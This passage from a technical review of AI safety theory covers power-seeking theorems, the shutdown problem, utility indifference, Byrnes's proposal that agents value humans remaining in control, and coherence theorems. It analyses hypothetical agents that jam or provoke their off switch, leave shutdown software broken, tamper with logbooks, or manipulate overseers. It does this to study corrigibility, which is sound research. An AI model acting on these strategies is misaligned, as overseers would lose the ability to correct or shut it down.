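Retargetability also varies with how capable the training method is. DQN, an early method for training agents on Atari games, never learned to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing its rewards couldn't make it leave. Go-Explore, a later method, explores the level much better, so changing the rewards is more likely to send its agents somewhere new. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve. On this view, trained agents have shown little power-seeking because they couldn't yet carry out plans to gain power, rather than because their rewards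 discouraged it.

### Gallow's three biases

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow starts from similar assumptions and reaches a weaker conclusion. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. In a draft titled *Instrumental Convergence?*, he grants for the sake of argument that without careful planning, Sia's desires would be like a random sample from all possible desires. In the 2024 version, *Instrumental Divergence*, he finds that rational choice would then bias her in three ways.

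One bias is towards choices that leave less to chance. Suppose Sia can have one outcome for certain or pick one of two coin tosses, each between two other outcomes, and each of the five outcomes has a random utility between 0 and 1. A coin toss is worth the average of its two outcomes' utilities, which is less likely to be extreme than a single utility. The certain outcome is therefore best about 38% of the time, compared with 31% for each coin toss, which is a small bias. It is also worst about 38% of the time. If there is only one coin toss, the certain outcome is best exactly half the time.

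Sia is also biased towards keeping her present desires. If she will later choose between two outcomes, her expected utility by her present desires is 2/3 if she keeps them until then, but only 1/2 if new random desires replace them. Bostrom also expected agents to protect their goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author dispute this, arguing that an agent that gives up a goal isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal after the change.

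The last bias is towards choices that provide more choices later, as with the lamp. Gallow found no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the three biases support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. These findings conflict with Turner's theorems less than they may seem to. The lamp example was built so that staying on leaves the machine with two more choices and being off leaves it with none. A real decision about survival or resources often has drawbacks too, and may close off some choices while opening others.

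Gallow also assumes that we can't infer anything about how much Sia likes one world from how much she likes another. But under most real preferences, similar worlds have similar value. If the machine values all four sequences of red and green equally, there are in effect only two outcomes, on and off, and the chance of staying on drops from 4 in 5 to 1 in 2. If it values them similarly but not equally, the chance is somewhere in between. This correlation can also raise the chance of staying on, for example when the machine prefers any coloured light to darkness.

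### Random utilities and trained systems

Designers don't choose an AI system's utility function at random, so it isn't obvious that these counts apply to real systems. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions and that some members of an orbit are more likely than others, but argue that it may still be hard to find the members that don't encourage power-seeking. If a million goals require an agent to stay on and only one doesn't, a designer who chooses carelessly will probably pick one of the million.

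The argument for power-seeking depends on which goals designers could plausibly choose. Turner later pointed out that people reward an agent for recognisable features, such as dots eaten in Pac-Man. Most ways of reassigning those rewards among game screens would give points for thousands of unrelated screens, and no one would write such a goal down. The argument still works if swapping the rewards for different outcomes turns each plausible goal that favours shutdown into a plausible goal that favours staying on. For example, suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching shapes, and can reach a triangle on the left or either a circle or a star on the right. Two-thirds of the ways to rank the three shapes send it right, and someone might plausibly choose any of these rankings. But if designers only ever choose goals that penalise power-seeking, the swapped versions aren't plausible, and the theorem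 can't be used to predict whether the agent will seek power.

Assuming that simpler utility functions are more likely causes a similar difficulty. When someone asked whether the results would still hold under that assumption, Shah first answered that a swap makes a function only slightly more complicated. Another reader objected that describing the swap might require describing the whole environment. If that takes 100 bits, and each extra bit halves a function's probability, the swapped function is 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely than the original. Shah withdrew the claim, though he still expected something similar to hold in practice.

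There is some evidence that random values can produce sensible behaviour outside toy examples. In the same discussion, one participant recalled an experiment with chess programs that gave every position a random score. Programs that searched more moves ahead consistently beat those that searched fewer. They did so by keeping more legal moves available, because a branch with more positions is more likely to contain a very high score. This supports the idea that the structure of a game can reward keeping one's options open whatever the goal is. But someone had written the programs' search procedure to maximise a score over future positions, and the experiment does not show whether training would produce anything like it.

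In 2023 Turner added a note to his work on histories, calling its narrow technical claims correct but practically irrelevant to making AI safe. He thought the work mistakenly treated reward as utility. In reinforcement learning, reward is mainly a signal that changes the network during training, and the trained agent need not want reward or maximise it. A theorem about the best behaviour for a given reward function therefore doesn't predict what a trained agent will do.

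The work on retargetability avoids part of this problem by treating the reward function as a setting of the training process and examining what kind of agent results. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards may instil different internal goals. Part of this could be tested by training agents in a simulated environment on many versions of a reward and recording how many avoid shutdown. If changing the reward mostly changes which final outcome the agents reach, the count of outcomes becomes relevant again. If it mostly changes how they act along the way, they resemble the agent with random rewards for its first action, which usually didn't climb down the ladder.

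## Human control as a preference about how things happen, 2015 to 2025

In the power-seeking theorems, shutdown is one of the states that an agent can enter and never leave. Other researchers have studied whether people can write a utility function for an agent that leaves its off switch alone. Such an agent would be corrigible, meaning that it would let people correct it or shut it down without trying to cause or prevent either. The best-known attempt failed, and in 2021 Byrnes suggested that an agent would also have to care whether people stay in control along the way.

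### Why an agent would jam or press its own off switch

An agent that cares only about future states compares the outcome if people switch it off with the outcome if they don't. Unless it values the two equally, it has a reason to influence whether they switch it off.

Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing its normal work and c points for being shut down, and its owners press the shutdown button half the time. If the agent leaves the button alone, it gets 5 + c/2 points on average. If it jams the button, it loses a point's worth of work and gets 9. If it behaves so alarmingly that its owners are certain to press the button, it gets c.

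| Value of shutdown (c) | Leave the button alone | Jam it | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| 9 | 9.5 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | 11 | 9 | 12 |

The agent jams the button if c is below 8 and provokes a press if c is above 10. In between, it leaves the button alone, but only because of the points it would lose by jamming. If it would lose only 0.1 points, c would have to be between 9.8 and 10. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proves in general that an agent has a reason to prevent shutdown if it values shutdown too little, and to cause it if it values shutdown too much.

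They considered the second case potentially very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its button might do deliberate harm to get people to press it. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) thinks this problem is less serious, because an agent that wants to be shut down and can reach its off button would press it instead of harming anyone if it escaped human control.

Programmers can't avoid the problem by adding a shutdown routine to the agent's code. As Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains, an agent that can edit its code and still wants only paperclips will see that the routine leads to fewer paperclips, and remove it.

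### Paying the agent to be indifferent

Soares and colleagues used a model with three steps. The agent takes an action a₁, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and takes a second action a₂. The programmers have a utility function U_N for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. They want to combine these into a single function U that meets five conditions:

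- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no reason to prevent a press.
- It has no reason to cause one.
- Any machines or successor agents it builds also obey the button.
- Otherwise it maximises U_N.

A fixed value for shutdown can't do this for long, because the agent's prospects change. If it wins the lottery, its normal work is suddenly worth more, and it has a reason to protect itself. Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's co-authors, had proposed a technique called utility indifference, which adjusts the value of shutdown as prospects change. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, U equals U_N if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it equals U_S plus a compensation

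f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press, a₁] − E[U_S | press, a₁]

where E is the average the agent expects. After a press, the expected total is therefore E[U_N | no press, a₁], exactly what the agent expects without one. It won't pay anything to change the chance of a press. It also shuts down when someone presses, because f depends only on the first action and so can't affect the choice of the second.

But the agent has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and the extra work of making the machines stop when someone presses the button lowers its score by 0.1 points. If someone presses the button and the machines don't stop, the score under U_S is −1,000.

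| Software | U_N without a press | U_S after a press | Compensation | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines obey the button | 9.9 | 4 | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| Machines ignore it | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The compensation grows by as much as the damage does, so the agent saves the 0.1 points and leaves the machines unresponsive to the button. It would do the same however large the damage or small the saving. Soares and colleagues trace this to a conflict between their last two conditions. Until someone presses the button, the agent has to act exactly like a maximiser of U_N, which wouldn't give up points for working shutdown software either.

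The formula also rewards the agent for pressing the button when it gets bad news. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 in expectation. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10, and the agent builds the arm. An agent without access to the button might commit to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that people press the button.

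Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this second failure, but found the first harder to fix. Arbital describes a proposal by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor in which the agent ignores whatever might cause the button to be pressed, so it has no reason to link the button to the coin. The suspected problem was that such an agent would misjudge the real world, where the button and other events are connected.

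Some simple learning agents already come close to indifference. Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, values each state by the best next state the agent could reach, so an interruption doesn't make the state before it look worse. A related method, SARSA, learns from what happened next and can learn to avoid places where people interrupt it, though a small change prevents this. Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, who established these results, assumed agents that can't modify themselves, so they didn't address whether an agent would keep its button.

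Researchers disagree about how much of the problem remains. A commenter on *Consequentialism & corrigibility* who had published on indifference methods thought the question of how to make them work was largely settled, while Byrnes described it as still open. Thornley later proposed achieving indifference another way, by training agents to have no preference about how long they run.

### Utility over histories was already there

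Byrnes first described this research as a search for a utility function over future states, and a commenter corrected him. The utility function in *Corrigibility* scores the first action, the observation and the second action together, which is the complete history in a three-step model. Armstrong's paper on indifference also defines rewards on histories, and the paper by Orseau and Armstrong gives a reward at every step. Byrnes accepted the correction and added a note to his post.

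So a restriction to final states doesn't explain the failures of 2015. The agent on the building site failed because it had to count any path on which it gave up points for shutdown software as a loss. An agent that valued working shutdown software for its own sake would give up the 0.1 points, but someone would then have to decide how much it should be willing to give up. Soares and colleagues raised this question without answering it, but warned that "at all costs" is the wrong answer, since an agent might then use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

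### What Yudkowsky told Ngo

In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated over chat how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. Ngo thought developers might build systems that understand the world much better than people do but are much less like agents. A system trained only to prove theorems, for example, could become far better at it than any person and still have no goals about the real world.

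Yudkowsky answered that a system that is very good at driving red cars is also very close to being able to drive blue ones, even if it was never trained on them. He thought the abilities needed for hard scientific work and for taking over the world were similarly close, because a scientist has to model the world and search for experiments that will have particular effects. He made a partial exception for theorem proving, where a powerful search might work without the system ever reasoning about itself. But he thought someone would need to act within a few months or years to stop other developers from building an AI that destroys the world, and he saw no way to do that with theorems alone.

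Yudkowsky told Ngo that manipulating people, and hiding the manipulation, are useful for a wide range of goals. He expected that developers could teach corrigibility only under safe conditions, and that the lesson was unlikely to carry over to much more intelligent systems in dangerous conditions. He also called corrigibility "anti-natural", meaning that it is extremely hard to build a system that plans coherently and is willing to let people switch it off, but has no reason to make them do so. This is the earlier dilemma about the value of c. He didn't claim that corrigibility is impossible, and said that his model of intelligence rules out very little. He thought that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could even build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5.

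The car comparison is about abilities, so it supports the prediction that a capable planner will know how to disable its off switch. But Yudkowsky allowed that one might ask for a system that can drive red cars and refuses to drive blue ones. The remaining dispute is whether such a refusal can persist in an agent that plans well.

### Two scores for every plan

Byrnes read Yudkowsky as suggesting that powerful AI will have preferences purely over future states, and thought that such preferences fundamentally conflict with corrigibility. Even an agent that wants whatever future its overseer would prefer might resist shutdown, take the overseer's brain apart to learn those preferences, and then satisfy them.

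His alternative is a paperclip maximiser that also cares about human control. It considers many possible plans and rates how well each one fits two concepts, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control". It combines the ratings, for instance in a weighted average, and picks a plan that does well on both. The agent would learn both concepts, much as people learn the concept of "going to the football game", which covers the journey, the match and what happens afterwards. People can recognise a plan that fits that concept.

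The word "remain" is essential. Suppose the agent has three plans and gets 5 extra points for human control.

| Plan | Paperclip points | Total if people must end up in control | Total if people must remain in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work under supervision | 6 | 11 | 11 |
| Lock people out, then hand control back | 9 | 14 | 9 |
| Lock people out for good | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The first two plans both leave people in control at the end. An agent that checks only the final state locks people out for as long as that helps, then hands control back just before the check. An agent that wants people to remain in control also counts what happens along the way, so it works under supervision.

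If the final state included a record of the lockout, like the heater log, that record would distinguish the first two plans. But Byrnes pointed out that an agent that cares what a logbook will say on some future date will tamper with the logbook if it can.

One commenter couldn't see why "the human remains in control" isn't a preference over future states, since it means that the human is in control at every future time. The disagreement is partly about words, because under Byrnes's test a preference that depends heavily on what happens during the plan doesn't count as a preference over future states.

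Another commenter argued that even a full history doesn't determine who was in control. Being able to switch off an AI means that it would stop if people wanted it to, whether or not they ever try. An agent that scores histories by whether the button and the shutdown match does well if people press the button and it stops, and also if they never press it. It therefore has a reason to manipulate them into whichever suits its other goals. Byrnes replied that the concept he had in mind does involve causes and what would have happened otherwise. A learned concept could include these, but that makes it harder to say exactly what the agent should learn.

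### Whether the concept survives a strong search

The agent judges plans using learned concepts, which may not hold in situations unlike any it has learned from. Byrnes suggested that the agent could notice when the ideas that make up a concept stop fitting together, and then rate the plan lower or ask a person. He called the problem important, hard and unsolved, though he knew of no argument that it makes the approach unworkable. He also wasn't sure that "the humans will remain in control" is the right concept, and thought it might need to be combined with others, such as "I'm being helpful".

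A commenter predicted that the agent's planner would look for ways to fool the test for human control. Byrnes compared the agent to Sally, who wants to save the rainforest. Her concept of saving the rainforest is in her own head, and she would refuse a machine that made her falsely believe she had succeeded. But he admitted that she might disagree with a colleague, Ahmed, about strange cases, such as moving every tree and animal to another planet. Each might think the other was exploiting a flaw in their idea of saving the rainforest.

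The same can happen without any intention to deceive. Suppose the agent multiplies its paperclip points by a score for human control between 0 and 1. Supervised work gets 6 × 1 = 6, and locking people out gets 10 × 0 = 0. The agent then finds another plan, in which people approve every decision but the agent chooses what they read. If this plan earns 9 paperclip points and the agent's learned concept of human control gives it 0.8, it gets 9 × 0.8 = 7.2, and the agent prefers it to supervised work. The more plans the agent can search, the more likely it is to find one like this. One of Byrnes's critics expected the highest-scoring plans under any such formula to be undesirable, and thought that an AI powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe would search hard enough to find them.

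Soares and colleagues had made a similar case against adding penalties for deception to a utility function. An agent that still gains from misleading its programmers will search for ways to mislead them that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compared adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. The criticism applies to Byrnes's agent to the extent that its desire for paperclips still gives it a reason to get around human control. His answer depends on the agent wanting people to stay in control, and wanting to keep that desire, as Sally does with the rainforest.

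### Self-modification and competition

An agent that can rewrite itself might remove its concern for human control, or build a successor without it. Byrnes replied that the agent would reject any plan to do either, because the plan would score very badly on "the humans will remain in control". This agent does better than the indifferent agent, which would drop its shutdown function if that saved any effort. Byrnes acknowledged that his reply doesn't cover an agent that changes itself by accident. The reply also depends on how much weight the agent gives human control relative to its other goals. In the example with three plans, the agent locks people out for good if human control is worth less than 4 points. It also does so if every plan makes ten times as many paperclips and control is still worth 5, because locking people out then scores 100 and leaving them in control scores 65. His critic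 asked whether an agent that weighs control heavily enough to be safe would still be useful.

Another worry is that the agent will lose to rivals that care only about results. Byrnes agreed that an AI that wants only paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares about other things, but he attributed this to the strategic situation rather than a flaw in the design. An AI that wants people to flourish is likewise at a disadvantage against one that is willing to remove all the oxygen from the atmosphere to stop its tiny factories from rusting. He expected his agent to be able to invent technologies and carry out long plans without supervision, since people care about more than future states and have still invented rocket engines. He was more concerned that making the learned concepts reliable might require extra precautions, such as human checks, that would slow the agent down.

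Other readers thought that Byrnes had kept too much concern for the future. One preferred systems with no external world to optimise, for which corrigibility would be almost the default. Byrnes placed himself between this view and Yudkowsky's. He thought such systems would be too weak to deal with the dangerous AI that someone would eventually build.

Byrnes's sharpest critic suggested inventing a toy world and writing down a utility function for "the human remains in control" in it, because preferences that sound compatible in words may conflict when stated mathematically. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, had tried harder and more concretely than Byrnes, and the critic took their failure as a sign that Byrnes was underestimating the difficulty. Byrnes answered that nobody knows how to formalise fuzzy learned concepts that extend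 over time, although human brains clearly use them. He added that he wouldn't publish a formal version if he had one, because he thought the information could be dangerous.

He also said that the critic had misread the post as a plan that would work, when he had meant it as a reply to the argument that this line of research is doomed. Someone can refute a claimed proof that an approach to a mathematical problem must fail without knowing how to make the approach succeed. In the same exchange, around 2025, he wrote that he was somewhat more sceptical of this research direction than he had been two years earlier.

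## Theorems that place value on states, and the assumptions they need, 2021 to 2024

Byrnes's sharpest critic wanted preferences about the path stated mathematically. Reinforcement learning researchers had been studying such preferences for a different reason. Much of their field assumes the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. It says that whatever people mean by a goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a numerical reward. But an ordinary reward depends only on the latest step, while a preference can depend on a whole history. The hypothesis is therefore true only of preferences that can be reduced to scores for single steps, and a further assumption is needed for those scores to depend on states alone.

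### A task that no reward can express

Abel and colleagues imagine that Alice has to convey a task to Bob, a learning agent that maximises whatever reward she gives it. Alice can describe the task by sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, by ranking policies, or by ranking trajectories of a fixed length. The rankings may leave some pairs uncompared. A reward function expresses the task if the total rewards from the starting state match her sorting or ranking. Some trajectory rankings fit no reward on single steps, as in the example of the agent that never repeats an action. Abel and colleagues found that some policy sortings and policy rankings also fit no such reward.

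One small example covers all three. An agent moves from a left state to a right state and takes action 1 or action 2 in each. Alice wants it to use each action exactly once. Let the rewards for actions 1 and 2 be a and b in the left state, and c and d in the right state, with any discount already included.

| Actions | Total reward | Acceptable to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | a + d | yes |
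| 2, then 1 | b + c | yes |
| 1, then 1 | a + c | no |
| 2, then 2 | b + d | no |

The two acceptable totals and the two unacceptable ones have the same sum, a + b + c + d. If both acceptable totals were higher than both unacceptable ones, their sum would be higher too, so no choice of numbers works. Changing the discount or the transition rule doesn't help. The same problem arises for an agent on a grid that may move in any direction but must then keep to it.

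Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and used an efficient algorithm to check whether any reward fitted each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had no fitting reward, and the share of sets with a fitting reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Tasks that no reward fits therefore also occur outside contrived examples, although the trends may depend on the environments chosen. Even when a task has a fitting reward in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both, so the reward designer has to know which environment the agent will act in.

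### Temporal indifference

Under the four standard axioms, every history has a utility, and one can always define the reward for a step as the amount it adds:

reward for the step = u(history with the step) − u(history without it)

These rewards add up to the utility of the complete history, but the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues identify a fifth axiom that removes this dependence, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Take any two histories A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires that

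u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the step t. An earlier step can shrink the difference between two futures, but it can't reverse it, and it has to shrink all such differences by the same factor.

Bowling and colleagues state the axiom as an indifference between lotteries. When γ is 1, the agent faces a fair coin toss between histories A and B, one of which will start with an extra step t. The agent must not care which history gets the extra step, even if it likes A much better than B.

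The theorem follows quickly. Let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the step t alone. The equation becomes

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

Applying it to each step of A in turn makes the utility of any history a discounted sum of rewards, with one reward and one discount for each kind of step. Conversely, any ranking of lotteries by such a sum satisfies all five axioms.

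An agent that keeps its promises breaks the fifth axiom. Suppose it can first promise the tenant to leave the heater off tonight, and later it either heats the room or waits. Waiting is worth 0 with or without the promise, but heating is worth 2 without it and −5 after it. The promise therefore changes the difference between heating and waiting from 2 to −5, which no factor between 0 and 1 can do. In the version with the coin, "promise and heat, or just wait" is worth −2.5 on average, while "promise and wait, or just heat" is worth 1. If γ is 1, the axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between these, but it prefers the second. Yet it satisfies the four standard axioms, because it gives each history a fixed number and maximises the average, so the money-pump arguments for those axioms give it no reason to change.

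Alice's task breaks the fifth axiom in the same way, since taking action 1 on the left makes action 2 better on the right, and taking action 2 on the left makes it worse. But an agent can also break the axiom without caring how things happen. In another of Bowling's examples, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1. An agent that strongly dislikes variation in the total picks the opposite of what it received, so the total is always 1. It cares only about the total, but it has to remember the first amount to choose the second.

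Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) make the case for something like the fifth axiom in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. They find it reasonable that if the present state contains everything relevant for predicting the future, it should also contain everything relevant for comparing possible futures. Under this condition, which they call memorylessness, what has already happened never changes which of two futures the agent prefers. The promise is a counterexample because heating the room would still break it, even if the tenant has forgotten it and it makes no difference to what will happen when the heater runs.

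An agent can reject memorylessness and still have preferences that are consistent over time. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms for a decision maker whose preferences depend on the full history and who always agrees with their future self. For example, before the promise-keeper promises, it wants to keep the heater off if it does promise, and it still wants to afterwards.

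*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) keeps memorylessness but drops continuity, so each step gets a list of numbers instead of one. The agent compares the totals of the first number and looks at the second only to break a tie. If the first number counts lies and the second measures warmth, no amount of warmth can justify a lie. In the model of regions and resources, a large enough gain could outweigh a fixed deduction for entering a region, but no gain could outweigh a rule of this kind. However, such an agent might sacrifice a great deal for a tiny reduction in its chance of lying later, much like the agent that keeps checking that it can still shut down.

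### A wish about what the agent would have done

The theorem also needs a rule for turning preferences between histories into preferences between policies. Bowling and colleagues rank one policy above another if it always produces the better distribution of histories from some point on. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this a natural choice but only one of several.

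The choice matters for a second case from the work on Alice and Bob. Alice accepts only one policy, which differs from an unacceptable one only in what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. Both policies produce identical histories, so no reward or preference over trajectories can distinguish them. Bowling and colleagues exclude her wish by assumption.

The earlier objection was that a full history doesn't determine whether people were in control. It concerns a wish of this kind, about what an AI would have done if someone had pressed its off switch. A designer could press the switch occasionally, so that a system that stops and one that resists produce different histories.

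### From steps to states

The five axioms don't imply that an agent cares only about states. In Bowling's theorem, the reward depends on an observation and an action. An agent that loses one point of reward whenever it lies, regardless of what came before, satisfies every axiom. Temporal indifference excludes preferences that link one step to another, such as a preference for keeping promises, but allows preferences about single actions.

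Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh order the possible assumptions by strength. With only the four standard axioms, each trajectory may need its own number. Adding memorylessness reduces this to two numbers for each transition, a reward and a factor that multiplies everything afterwards. A stronger condition, additivity, requires that replacing one shared beginning with another never changes a comparison, even when both options are parts of larger lotteries. This removes the factor, so utility is a plain sum of rewards.

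Only the last and strongest condition puts the value on states. Under path-obliviousness, the agent compares trajectories by their first and last states and ignores everything in between. Its utility is then

u(trajectory) = Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

where Φ, the potential, assigns a number to each state. If Φ is 0, 5 and 10 for 18, 19 and 20 degrees, warming the room from 18 to 20 is worth 10 by any route, which gives exactly the preferences of agent A. This is the closest any of these theorems comes to the claim that an agent's utility function concerns states of the world. But the theorem can't support that claim, because anyone who assumes path-obliviousness has already assumed that the agent doesn't care about the path.

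### Putting the past into the state

When a sum of rewards cannot express a task, a designer can often fix this by adding memory to the state. In Alice's task, the right-hand state splits in two, one for each action the agent may have taken on the left. She can then give a point for action 2 in one and for action 1 in the other. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a similar case, in which a reward machine produces an ordering of policies that ordinary rewards cannot. A reward machine keeps a memory of what has happened and changes the reward accordingly. Abel and Ho cite related work by Ávila Pires and colleagues, who add a running total to the state so that an agent can aim to keep the total within a range.

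The promise-keeper needs only one extra bit, which records whether the agent promised. With three temperatures, that makes six states, and heating can be penalized in the three that include a promise. A complete record grows much faster with the number of steps, which is one reason Abel and colleagues gave for studying rewards that depend only on the latest step. Developers have a similar practical reason to prefer such rewards, because standard planning and learning methods work well with them.

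The repair weakens the narrow-outcome claim. With the extra bit, the promise-keeper maximises rewards on states and actions, so it is no longer an exception to the reward hypothesis. But its best outcomes are now those at 20 degrees with no promise broken, so it leaves the heater off on an evening when it has promised to. The second link in the argument about AI becomes easier to defend, because "states" can now include almost anything about the past. But an agent can score highly on such states while keeping its promises to people, which makes the fourth link harder to defend. To predict that an agent will override people, one has to assume that it scores states by features such as temperature, which it can achieve with or without their consent.

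The agent could tamper with any record of the promise within its reach, as with Byrnes's logbook. A designer can keep the record out of the agent's reach. Bowling and colleagues allow for this in a version of their theorem where the preferences belong to a designer who may observe more than the agent does.

### Working backwards from the final state

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, begin by asking which policies an agent could follow if it valued only the final state. The agent sees the whole state at every step, and its action determines the next state with no randomness. Its policy may depend on the time as well as on the state.

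Suppose P and Q are the only two final states, and the agent can reach either of them from X and from Y. From X it picks P, and from Y it picks Q.

| Starting state | The policy picks | Also available | If the policy is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | P | Q | value of P ≥ value of Q |
| Y | Q | P | value of Q ≥ value of P |

Both inequalities hold only if P and Q have the same value, in which case every policy is equally good. So no strict ranking of the final states fits the policy.

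The general theorem extends this to any number of steps and final states. Some policies are optimal only if all final states have the same value, and these are exactly the policies whose inconsistent choices link all the final states. To prove this, Wentworth and Lorell define the value of an earlier state as the highest final value the agent can reach from it. An optimal policy always moves to an available state with the highest value, so if it sometimes picks P over Q and sometimes Q over P at the same time step, P and Q must have equal values. The final states the policy then reaches from P and from Q must also have equal values. These equalities form chains, and if the chains connect all the final states, all final states have the same value.

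If the chains leave at least two separate groups, the policy's choices between groups never contradict one another. One can therefore rank the groups to fit those choices and give higher-ranked groups higher values. The policy is then optimal for values that aren't all equal.

If ten starting states each offer both P and Q, there are 1,024 policies, but only two of them, "always P" and "always Q", fit a strict ranking. Under Shah's construction, by contrast, all 1,024 maximise some utility function. The theorem does not assume a trader who exploits the agent, since the agent faces the choices whether or not anyone offers it a deal. Wentworth and Lorell expect the result to extend to nearly optimal agents, though the values of P and Q may then differ slightly.

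The heated room shows what a violation can look like. With two steps left, an agent warms the room from 18 to 19 degrees, although it could reach 20, but if the room is already at 19, the agent warms it to 20. If the agent cares only about the final temperature, it must value 19 and 20 equally, but if it cares about the trajectory, it may want to raise the temperature by one degree at a time, perhaps to avoid a shock to someone asleep. The theorem doesn't quite exclude this policy, because values of 0, 1 and 1 for 18, 19 and 20 degrees still make it optimal, but those values don't explain why the agent stops at 19 when it starts from 18.

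Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a policy that always stays in its current state, although it could reach any other. From any starting state, it chooses that state over all the others, so all states must have equal value. An agent that never interferes with anything therefore fails their test completely, even though "don't interfere" is a consistent preference about the agent's own actions.

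### Free rewards and paths that never meet

Wentworth and Lorell point out that the restriction disappears if one can choose rewards freely at every step, because one can then reward whatever the policy does, as in Shah's construction. They compare the theorem to electric fields. Any field is possible if charges can be placed anywhere, but the possible fields in a vacuum are much more limited. Similarly, consistency restricts an agent's choices at times and places that it doesn't care about directly.

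A reader asked about an agent that cares about one moment in the middle as well as the end. The reply was that the theorem could cover this case as long as there is enough "empty space" in which the agent gets no reward. Agent B, which loses 3 points for running the heater in the first step, is an example. After that step, B has either lost the points or kept them, and it chooses exactly as it would if it cared only about the final temperature. An agent that wants never to lie has much less empty space, because its preference applies whenever it speaks.

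Byrnes pointed out that the theorem also excludes nothing if the agent always starts in the same state and no two paths lead to the same place, like the branches of a tree. Each final state then has only one route to it, so any route is the best way to reach the state where it ends. Wentworth agreed. The room with a complete heater log is such a tree. The theorem excludes anything only if different paths can lead to the same state and that state keeps no record of which path was taken.

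### Hidden information and records of the past

Real agents don't see the whole state of the world, and Wentworth and Lorell write that their proof doesn't work for such agents. An agent that doesn't know which state it is in can't choose by comparing the values of the states it could move to. It may want the same prize on Monday and Tuesday but go left one day and right the next because it has different information about where the prize is. It may also change the world to store information for later, such as by leaving itself a note, and the change may look pointless to an observer. Ideally, a theorem for such agents would derive both their beliefs and their values from their choices.

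The theorem also depends on what the state contains. One reader imagined an agent that goes to Prize Room A when it enters by the front door and Prize Room B when it enters by the side door, though it can reach either room from both doors. No strict ranking of the two rooms fits these choices. But if the state includes the agent's route and the agent gets 3 points for going straight ahead, "Room A by the front door" and "Room A by the side door" are different states, and the policy is optimal. Wentworth accepted this account.

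Another reader thought that "preferences over future states" hardly restricts anything, since one can always restate a preference about the path as a preference about the traces the path leaves. Byrnes replied that this is true only in an irrelevant sense. A wish never to use one's little finger might correspond to some condition on the speeds of countless air molecules on 1 January 2050, but nobody could write that condition down or check it. As far as anyone can measure, many paths lead to the same state, partly because an agent can alter records such as a logbook. Byrnes would count a record that nobody could ever alter as a way to build an agent with preferences over trajectories.

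A participant on the other side of the exchange argued that rule-based behaviour is too complicated to count as a preference over histories of the universe, because describing it would probably take about 2 to the power of 10⁸⁰ bits. An arbitrary list of acceptable histories might need that many, but "never use your little finger" is as short a rule as the one about the heater's first step. In Byrnes's example, the description becomes enormous only when someone turns the rule into a condition on the final state.

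### From long-range planning to a narrow target

Wentworth argued that the theorem matters because of long-range planning. Most behaviour fits some utility function, but usually one that concerns only the system's immediate surroundings. In his view, a system that makes and carries out long-term plans, and so has a large effect on distant parts of the world, must behave as if it maximised a utility function over those parts. He also thought it easy to argue that future AI systems will use resources efficiently, because people can measure resource use and will train systems to be efficient.

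The reader who raised the point about traces agreed that a long-range planner is much more worrying than a system that cares only about its surroundings. But they thought it was a large leap from making long-term plans and having some preference about a resource to pursuing as much of it as possible. The theorem supports this objection because it also covers agents that are easy to satisfy, like the one that disliked only a quarter of its possible states. Such an agent can also have preferences about the path, and these can decide which of its many acceptable endings it chooses.

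Each of these theorems assumes the restriction to states rather than deriving it. Bowling and colleagues assume that earlier steps can't reverse later preferences, and derive rewards for observations and actions. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive values on states by assuming that the agent ignores the path. Wentworth and Lorell assume that only the final state has value, and derive how an agent must choose on the way there. Their theorem supports the claim that advanced agents will steer the future into a small set of states, but only for agents that already care mainly about a distant result and have strict requirements for it.

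## Incomplete preferences, and agents trained to compare only trajectories of equal length, 2023 to 2026

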